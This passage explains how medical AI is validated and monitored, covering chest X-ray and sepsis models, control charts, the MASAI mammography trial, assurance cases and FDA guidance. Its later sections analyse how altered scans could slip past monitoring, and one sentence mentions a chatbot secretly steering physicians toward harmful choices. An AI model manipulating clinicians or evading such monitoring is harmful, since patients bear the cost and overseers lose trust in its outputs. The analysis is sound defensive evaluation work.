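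Real hospitals tend to differ in all these ways at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. People also labeled the Indiana images by reading the radiologists' reports, while the NIH and Mount Sinai used different computer programs to extract the diagnosis from theirs.

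The table gives each network's AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues tested the network trained on both sources on a mixture of new images from both, and it scored 0.931, far above its score on either source alone. The network could get much of that score by identifying where an image came from. Pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so a program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both. Clues included the markers that technicians place on an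 X-ray to tell left from right.

To test this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's, the network did better on new images from those hospitals than one trained on balanced sets, but it did no better on images from Indiana.

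The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is slightly better than its score within either of the hospitals that supplied its training images. The 0.931 is therefore misleading, and the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is poor evidence that the network got worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at only one of the two large hospitals did worse at the other, which is clearer evidence of a decline.

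### Equal scores, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail in different ways elsewhere. A mismatch between hospitals therefore can't be the whole problem. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same design and training images and varying only the random numbers from which the last stage of training started.

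The ten networks had similar scores on 3,712 ordinary test images. Their scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also compared two of the networks in detail. On images from familiar cameras, a given predicted probability of disease corresponded to about the same actual rate of disease for both networks, but on images from the new camera the rates differed.

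D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Training on the same images can produce many different networks that score equally well on the test set, and which one the developers get depends on chance. A hospital that retrains its network and gets the same test score therefore can't assume that the new version will handle an unfamiliar scanner as the old one did. It has to test the new version on images from that scanner.

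D'Amour and colleagues' similar experiment on skin conditions gives weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten networks varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this in three of the four types they checked. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is not very surprising among four tests, and they describe these results as exploratory.

### What counts as a correct prediction

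The medical prediction tool best known for failing outside its developer's own tests was a statistical formula, not a neural network. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, sold it to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The formula raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

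Much of the gap came from how Epic labelled sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The formula therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded predictions made after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

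The formula's results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUROCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic replaced the formula in 2022 with a model that combines many decision trees. Each hospital retrains the model on its own patients. It isn't a neural network either, but the evaluation problems are the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

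The same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to 42%.

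In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition of sepsis by scoring the new model's predictions for the same 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals against three accepted definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 by the definition hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 by the one common in research and 0.85 by the one for public-health surveillance, and a seller could truthfully quote any of these. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

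X-ray networks have the same difficulty. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (2021) describes a pneumonia network that did better on outside images than on images from the study that had supplied its training data. The researchers traced this to the labels, since the outside set had more images on which the human readers agreed. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* (2023) reports that networks that had done well on a public collection lost up to 19 points of F1 at a hospital that also used laboratory tests for germs to establish the diagnosis. A hospital should check how both sets of images were labeled before it compares its results with a published score.

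### Checking a sample of scans

Because a score from elsewhere may not apply, the hospital has to keep evaluating the network while using it. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. The review relied on approval documents for 692 devices, so some manufacturers may have had plans that the documents left out. European manufacturers are legally required to monitor their devices, as *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025) notes.

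Reports of harm are no substitute for evaluating a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, but people may also fail to notice or report their errors. A missed collapsed lung is harder to notice than a crash involving one of Waymo's cars, because someone has to look for it.

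If radiologists reread a random 1,000 of the scans that the network marked as clear, they would find far too few misses to estimate a rate. The hypothetical network marks about 96,000 scans a year as clear, and 50 of those are misses, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.5 misses on average.

Rereading the scans on which the network was least certain is more efficient. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 5,000 clear scans that came closest to setting off an alarm. Rereading 1,000 of those would find about eight misses, and multiplying by five gives the correct estimate of 40 for the group. Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing cases for labelling in a similar way, because expert labels are expensive and often arrive late.

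The other ten misses, on which the network was confident, are spread over 91,000 scans. Even if radiologists reread 3,000 of these scans and found no error, the rule of three would still allow for up to 91 misses a year. The hospital can look for misses in later records, such as CT scans or return visits, but these exist only for patients who had a reason to come back. Billing codes can also stand in for expert labels, but they have the weakness already seen with Epic's formula.

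The hospital should also decide in advance what would count as a problem, because otherwise people can explain away a bad month. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) recommends that a monitoring plan specify the performance measures, the patient groups and equipment types to examine separately, the smallest usable sample, and how often to review the results. It suggests routine monthly reviews.

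Some checks need no labels. A statistical test can compare patients' ages or image brightness before and after a certain date, and may reveal a new scanner setting within days. But it doesn't show whether the change affects the network's performance. With 100,000 scans a year, even a trivial difference in brightness will be statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues therefore test for a shift first, then separately test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount.

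### Control charts

Once the labels arrive, the hospital has to distinguish a real decline in performance from chance. Factories have long used control charts for this. Suppose the hospital eventually identifies every collapsed lung, about 83 a month. If the model misses 5% of them, the hospital should expect about four misses a month, with a standard deviation of about two. A common rule is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 11 or more misses in a month.

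When nothing is wrong, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 30 years. But if the miss rate doubles to 10%, the chart has only a 21% chance of raising an alarm in any one month, so the hospital waits five months for one on average. The chart is slow because each month's result uses only that month's data.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. One version suited to this hospital works as follows:

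1. Start at zero.
2. Add 13 points for every missed collapsed lung.
3. Subtract 1 point for every one that the network finds, but never go below zero.
4. Investigate when the score reaches 115.

At a miss rate of 5%, the score changes by 0.05 × 13 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.3 points per case on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10%, it rises by 0.4 points per case. False alarms are about as rare as before, one in 30 years, but the chart detects a doubled miss rate after about 255 cases, or three months. In those three months the network would miss about 25 patients, half of them because of the decline.

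Both charts track an average over the whole hospital. A separate chart for the portable machine would accumulate data very slowly, because that machine images only about ten collapsed lungs a year. *CUBICS* has the same problem with its separate failure rates, because each added two-way distinction, such as day or night, doubles the number of situations that need their own evidence.

### Looking more than once

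Many hospitals would instead run an ordinary significance test every month and investigate whenever p falls below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After twelve months, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the hospital runs separate tests for ten groups of patients, a false alarm is almost certain.

Some sequential tests stay valid however often people check the results. One kind uses an evidence value that starts at 1. After each case of collapsed lung, the hospital multiplies this value by the probability of the result if the miss rate were 10%, divided by its probability if the miss rate were 5%. A miss therefore doubles the value (0.10/0.05), and a correct detection multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95).

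If the true miss rate is 5%, the value behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The hospital can therefore check the value after every patient and investigate if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the miss rate is 10% from the start, the value takes about 160 cases, or two months, to reach 20.

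The guarantee slows detection if the network works well at first. After a year at a 5% miss rate, the evidence value would typically have fallen to about one 18-millionth. If the miss rate then doubled, the value would take nearly another year to climb to 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The evidence value is a good choice for a network that has just gone into use, while the CUSUM is better for one that has run well for years. Dolin and colleagues also point to related methods that limit false alarms when a hospital runs many monitors at once.

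### Estimates without labels

All of these methods need labels, and researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without them. They usually start with the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Suppose that on labelled scans the network's average confidence is 98%, but only 96% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by two points. If its average confidence on a new hospital's unlabelled scans is 93%, subtracting the two points gives an estimated accuracy of 91%.

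Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved on this by correcting the confidence separately for each class. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction suits neither. They also averaged several measures of confidence. They tested this method, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings, including outlining organs and lesions in MRI scans. The table gives the average error of its estimates for classifiers, in percentage points.

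| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to be useful, but a hospital needs to know the sensitivity. The X-ray network finds 95% of collapsed lungs, and an estimate 16 points too low would put this at 79%. An estimate too high by the same amount could make a network that misses a fifth of cases look nearly perfect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MOVAL, because two of the three classification tasks used everyday photographs with artificial damage and few training examples of some classes. On the easier of the two, with ten classes, the error in sensitivity was 9.5 points. Estimates with that much error still could not reveal a doubling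 of the X-ray network's miss rate from 5% to 10%.

Label-free estimates assume that a given level of confidence means the same chance of being right at the new hospital as at the old one. Unlabelled images cannot confirm this. When the invented hospital began to confirm diagnoses by CT, the images and the network's outputs did not change, so any label-free estimate would have stayed the same while the miss rate rose from 5% to 21%. The assumption failed in a real case with the retina networks, where two networks whose confidence meant the same thing on familiar cameras differed on a new one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method can work for every kind of shift, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

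Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask for less than a full estimate. Their method decides only whether accuracy on new data has fallen by more than a chosen margin:

1. Take labelled data that the developers didn't use for training, and compute twelve signals for each input, such as the network's highest probability and its lead over the next one.
2. Fit a simple formula that predicts from these signals whether the network's answer is right.
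3. Apply the formula to the labelled test set and to the new, unlabelled data, and average the results.
4. Use a statistical test to compare the averages. The answer is "suitable" if the evidence shows that accuracy has fallen by less than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

This treats a network as unsafe until it is shown to be safe, as a safety test should. In about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the network's accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points, and the filter approved none of those networks. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller.

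Its guarantee against false approval again depends on the formula being as reliable on the new data as on the test set. If the formula overestimates accuracy by one point on the test set but by four on the new data, a margin of three points shrinks to 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a few new cases and adjusting the margin.

The filter is also based only on average accuracy. If the X-ray network stopped detecting collapsed lungs altogether, its accuracy would drop by only 0.95 percentage points, so a filter that caught every drop of three points could miss this failure. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address safety-critical uses in which individual errors matter.

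### When an alarm prevents the harm

Even expert labels can mislead if the system has influenced what happened to the patient. Suppose a sepsis model raises 400 alarms, and 100 of those patients would develop sepsis without treatment. The model misses another 100 cases, so 25% of its alarms are correct and it finds half of all cases. If doctors respond to every alarm with antibiotics, and this prevents sepsis in 60 of the 100 patients, the records will show 40 correct alarms and 360 false ones. Only 10% of the alarms will then appear correct, and the model will appear to find only 29% of cases. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn that patients like those 60 are safe.

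An alarm can also affect the records used to judge whether it was correct. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the definition of sepsis included a doctor ordering a culture and giving at least two doses of antibiotics. If a doctor does this only because of an alarm, a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason may be recorded as having sepsis. Doctors in that study saw the new model's alarms, so its results could be distorted in either direction. The share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests no large effect, but the old formula was already raising alarms before then.

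Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians the scores it produced every 15 minutes. *CUBICS* proposes the same for machine-learning components in general and calls it shadow mode. But nobody benefits from the predictions in shadow mode, and the evidence covers only the period before the system goes into use.

Doctors' suspicions can still affect a model's measured performance when it runs silently. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Discarding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUROC. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a similar restriction lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the size of the effect seems to vary between hospitals.

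After launch, a hospital could withhold a random tenth of the alarms and track those patients' outcomes. In the example, 40 patients would go without an alarm and ten of them would develop sepsis, which recovers the true figure of 25%. But treatment would have prevented sepsis in six of those ten. Few hospitals could justify that for a system they believed in, although it might be acceptable where doctors doubt that the alarms help.

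The X-ray network is easier to evaluate because it identifies what an image already shows instead of predicting what will happen to the patient. A radiologist who doesn't know the network's answer or the patient's treatment can label the stored scan months later, and the treatment can't change that label. Treatment can distort the labels only if the hospital judges the network by whether patients got worse.

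### Would monitoring notice an attack?

If someone altered ten of the year's 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs, misses would rise from 50 to about 60. That total would look normal, because chance alone produces from about 37 to 63 misses in an ordinary year. The score on the CUSUM chart would still fall by an average of 0.17 points per case and would probably not reach 115 that year. If the attacker altered 100 scans, misses would rise to about 145 and the chart would probably raise an alarm within six weeks. This assumes that the hospital discovers every miss.

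If a radiologist reread 1,000 random clear scans, there would be a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten altered ones among them, and the radiologist would take it for an ordinary miss. Rereading the scans on which the network was least certain would be even less likely to find one, because the 2018 attacks left medical classifiers fully confident in their wrong answers. Label-free estimates would count those answers as almost certainly correct, and Pouget and colleagues state that they assume nobody is trying to deceive their filter.

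Monitoring is more likely to detect altered scans if the hospital counts alarms separately for each clinic that sends them. Suppose 500 clinics each send 200 scans a year, and a doctor at one of them alters ten healthy scans to show a collapsed lung in order to bill for treatment. Ten extra alarms would be hard to notice among the hospital's 3,920, but that clinic would have about 17 alarms instead of the expected eight. Chance would produce a count that high at only one or two of the 500 clinics in a year, so someone could look into each case. An attacker who knew about the check could spread the altered scans over several clinics or several years to avoid detection.

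Counting errors would not let the hospital detect an attack on a single patient, because the attack would add only one miss to about fifty. The hospital would need image fingerprints to detect it.

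## What makes an evaluation believable to others

Suppose a company offers the hospital the X-ray network and reports that the network read 3,000 scans of collapsed lungs without a miss. By the rule of three, the miss rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The hospital can easily check that arithmetic, but it can't tell from the report who chose the scans, whether the developers had already used them, or whether someone left out scans that the network got wrong. Any of these could make the conclusion false even if the arithmetic is correct.

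The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that even if a software system meets all its requirements, people have no good reason to depend on it until someone shows them evidence that it does.

### How a correct calculation can mislead

The company has to commit to its claim before the test. If the network misses one small collapse among the 3,000, the company could report that it missed none of the 2,600 large ones. That claim would have been legitimate if the company had made it beforehand, but choosing the claim afterwards lets the company explain away any failure. The hospital should ask for a claim dated before the test, with a definition of a miss, the patients and machines covered, and the miss rate the test is meant to rule out.

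The claim should also state the conditions it depends on. The National Research Council gives the example of guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

The test scans have to be new to the developers. Suppose they train 20 versions of the network, each of which misses 5% of collapsed lungs, and test them all on the same 400 positive scans. Each version should miss about 20, but if the versions err independently, the luckiest will miss only about 12. The company would then sell that version as one that misses 3%, though it would probably miss 5% on a new set of scans. Real versions share many of their errors, so luck would help less. Someone other than the developers has to keep the scans, because even honest developers can get misleading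 results this way.

An outside evaluator is useful because every test involves choices that can make the network look better than it is. Epic's sepsis prediction model did much better in the company's own analysis than at the University of Michigan, which defined sepsis differently. Outsiders also found thirteen defences against adversarial examples to be much weaker than their designers had reported. But outsiders need to be able to afford the work, and the National Research Council suggests that reviewing the evidence for a system should cost no more than a tenth as much as assembling that evidence.

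The evaluator also has to report every failure, including those on scans that seem like an unfair test. In the study of Epic's newer sepsis model, leaving out some cases made the model look considerably better at Michigan. A company can also leave out whole tests, for example by trying its network at ten hospitals and publishing only the best three results. Registering each test publicly before it starts makes this harder, because outsiders can see that a result is missing.

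An evaluation result applies only to the version of the network that was tested, since even networks with equal test scores can behave differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. A hospital therefore needs to know that it is installing the tested version.

Finally, the report should state a threat model, even if only to say that nobody tried to attack the network. Without a threat model, a company can quote whichever robustness result looks best, such as a high score against random noise, even if the network fails every time it is attacked.

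### The MASAI trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial meets most of these conditions. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

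Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

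The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. This is a good choice because it doesn't depend on anyone rereading the images. If a missed cancer grows, a doctor will usually find it, whether or not anyone suspects the AI. The table combines figures from Gommers and colleagues with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

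| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20 even at the upper end of its confidence interval. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. A reader can trust the result partly because the researchers chose the margin before seeing the data.

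The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports, including ecancer's, attributed to AI. The confidence interval includes both a 35% reduction and an 18% increase, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction non-significant. Because interval cancers are rare, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

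The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed unnoticed for at least two years, and some might never have caused harm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Finding them earlier may well save lives, but the trial has not yet measured deaths.

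The benefit for hospitals is clearer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and the evidence that this did not lead to many more missed cancers is about as good as any in medical AI.

The trial meets most of the conditions. The researchers registered it and defined the main outcome and margin in the protocol. The developers could not have trained the program on the women's mammograms, because these were taken during the trial. The funders listed in the paper are Swedish public bodies and cancer charities, not the program's maker. The researchers excluded 19 of the 105,934 women from the analysis.

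The trial also tested only Transpara 1.7, which now has a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but the top score decides which women get a second reader, so a clinic using version 2.1 would send different mammograms to two radiologists than the trial did.

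ecancer lists further limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It also tested a team. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results give no failure rate for the program alone, and Gommers warned that they do not support replacing radiologists.

The MASAI trial had no threat model either, since nobody tried to fool the program. If an attacker lowered a mammogram's score from 10 to 1, the image would be read by one radiologist instead of two, and the mark on the tumour might also disappear. The trial gives no estimate of how often the remaining radiologist would then miss the cancer.

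### Assurance cases

Few devices will get a trial of 100,000 people, so a hospital usually has to combine several weaker pieces of evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of such arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Each case has claims, evidence, and arguments explaining why the evidence supports the claims. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

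The invented hospital might start from the claim that its network and a radiologist together miss fewer than one collapsed lung in 1,000. It could divide this into five smaller claims:

- The correct answers used in the test are more reliable than the target. The evidence would be CT scans of the test patients.
- The test scans resemble the hospital's own. The evidence would be a comparison of patients, machines and severity.
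- The hospital runs the version that the evaluators tested. The evidence would be a digital fingerprint of the network's file.
- Nobody alters an image between the scanner and the network. The evidence would be a fingerprint of each image and the access logs.
- The radiologist catches most of the network's misses. The evidence would be a test on scans that the network had missed.

The hospital also has to argue that these five claims together are enough. For instance, they don't cover what happens when the network is switched off, and a reviewer could reject the case for that reason even if all five were true.

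Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as three missed collapsed lungs in the first month of use. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that the claim is false. An example is the discovery that every test patient was already so ill that the collapse was obvious. The writer of the case records each defeater in it, then answers the defeater with new evidence or weakens the claim.

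The people who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, and a neat diagram can make weak evidence look strong. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to prove the main claim false, which is a good job for the outside evaluator. People still make the final judgement that a case is adequate. Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods for combining all the doubts into one level of confidence as very much a research topic. Conservative Bayesian inference can give a number for the failure rate, but there is no accepted way to add the chance that the labels are wrong or that the hospital has overlooked a hazard.

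An assurance case is useful mainly because it shows a reviewer what to check. A hospital that receives only a system's test score has to guess what the developers assumed. The National Research Council says that developers can rarely make a convincing case after they finish the system, because the need for evidence should influence how they build it.

### Making the network matter less

Zhao argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that judging it from the network alone is misleading. A designer can often make a claim about the network easier to support by making less of the system depend on the network.

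Limiting when the network acts reduces the evidence needed to support its use. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a safety monitor with separate guards for the system's environment, health and behaviour. If a hospital's network does worst on scans from an old portable machine, a guard could send those scans straight to a radiologist. The hospital would then need no evidence about how the network performs on them. The guard is also much easier to verify than the network, because it only has to read the machine's serial number.

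Another way is to add a second check. If the network misses one collapsed lung in 1,000 and the checker misses one in 100, the obvious calculation is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

both miss = (network misses) × (share of the network's misses that the checker also misses)

If the checker misses 30% of the collapsed lungs that the network misses, both miss 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the first answer. The checker's overall miss rate could still be one in 100, because the network's misses are a small part of all collapsed lungs. Testing the network and the checker separately would not reveal the problem.

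*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, for example, examined 1,254 breast cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of them at screening, and the other 305 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. An AI program gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers. If any lower score counts as a miss, the program missed 252 cancers. The program and the radiologists both missed 183, about three times the 61 expected if their failures were independent.

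Counting every lower score as a miss likely overstates the program's errors, because many of the 183 cancers were probably invisible at the time. ecancer cites estimates that only 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. But both readers will miss a cancer that doesn't show on the image, even if neither has made a mistake.

Two networks may also fail together if they learned from the same labelled scans. If the people who labelled the scans overlooked faint collapses, both networks will have learned to classify faint collapses as clear. Giving the networks different designs would not help much. The checker should have different training data or, better, a different source of information, such as a CT scan or the patient's oxygen level.

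Attackers also undermine the independence of checks. An image crafted to fool one network often fools another of the same design, so the second is a poor check on the first. A radiologist is a better check against changes too small to see. But if the attacker can replace the whole file with a healthy person's scan, both the network and the radiologist will classify it as clear.

### How much testing a checker saves

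Showing that the network alone meets the target of one miss in 1,000 takes a test of 3,000 collapsed lungs with no misses. If the hospital already knows that a radiologist overlooks at most 30% of the collapsed lungs the network misses, the network can miss one in 300, and a test of about 900 with no misses is enough. If the radiologist overlooks only 1% of them, the network can miss one in ten, and a test of 30 with no misses is enough.

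But the hospital also has to establish how often the radiologist misses a collapsed lung that the network has missed. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 30%, the hospital would need the radiologist to catch nine of the network's misses in a row. If the network misses one collapsed lung in 300, finding nine misses takes about 2,700 collapsed lungs, nearly as many as the hospital needed in the first place. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 catches in a row, which takes about 3,000 collapsed lungs if the network misses one in ten.

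Adding a checker therefore saves a lot of testing if evidence about the checker can come from outside the same stream of patients, but little if it can't. The hospital could collect scans that the same network missed at thirty other hospitals and mix them with ordinary scans for its radiologists to read. It could also use a checker simple enough for engineers to verify directly, like the guard that reads the serial number.

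### Do people catch the network's errors?

The National Research Council advises that if a system is dependable only when people act in a certain way, those people are part of the system. The evidence should then include the probability that they act that way. If a radiologist checks a network's answers, for example, the evidence should include the probability that the radiologist notices an error after seeing the network's answer.

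The rate at which people catch an AI system's errors can be low. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. They were choosing among several categories of suspicion, so many of these errors were less serious than missing a cancer, and the figures can't replace the 30% above. But the radiologists could rate most such images correctly, and wrong suggestions often led them to wrong ratings. The physicians whom a chatbot secretly steered towards harmful choices also had trouble recognizing bad advice.

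The hospital therefore has to measure how often its radiologists miss errors while working as they normally would, with the network's answer on the screen and the usual number of scans to read. The formula should use this rate, not the miss rate of a person reading alone. The radiologists should not know which scans contain planted errors. If scans with errors are much more common in the test than in ordinary work, the radiologists may become more alert than usual and catch more errors than they would in practice.

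The hospital can avoid much of this influence by hiding the network's answer until the radiologist has decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore flag additional cases, but its result could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion at the first reading.

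A fully separate human check takes more of radiologists' time, because every image still needs its full number of readers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. MASAI's 44% saving came from letting the AI decide which images needed a second reader, so a clinic can't have both that saving and a fully separate check. MASAI's results include whatever influence the AI had on the radiologists, so they are good evidence that this influence did no great harm on balance with that version of the AI and those radiologists.

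### American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a medical device. Its most detailed advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". Companies could depart from its recommendations even if it were final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

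Companies that followed the draft would meet several of the conditions. Under the draft, they should describe the performance criteria they set before the study. They should keep test data away from the developers and generally take it from different sites than the training data, for example from at least three geographically diverse American sites. When clinicians supply the correct answers, the company should explain how many clinicians there were, what they saw and how much they disagreed. It should also justify leaving out any scans and give results with confidence intervals for important groups of patients, sites and machines.

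The FDA also wants to know about any difference between the version tested and the version released, partly to make sure that nobody has adjusted the network after seeing the test data. The weakness is that the agency's independent reviewers mostly review tests that the company has run or paid for.

FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned updates. A company can submit a plan describing its intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the agency authorises the device with that plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. The update procedure is then fixed instead of the device version. That is a reasonable compromise if the procedure includes a new test on unseen scans, but a weak one if developers reuse the same test set for every update.

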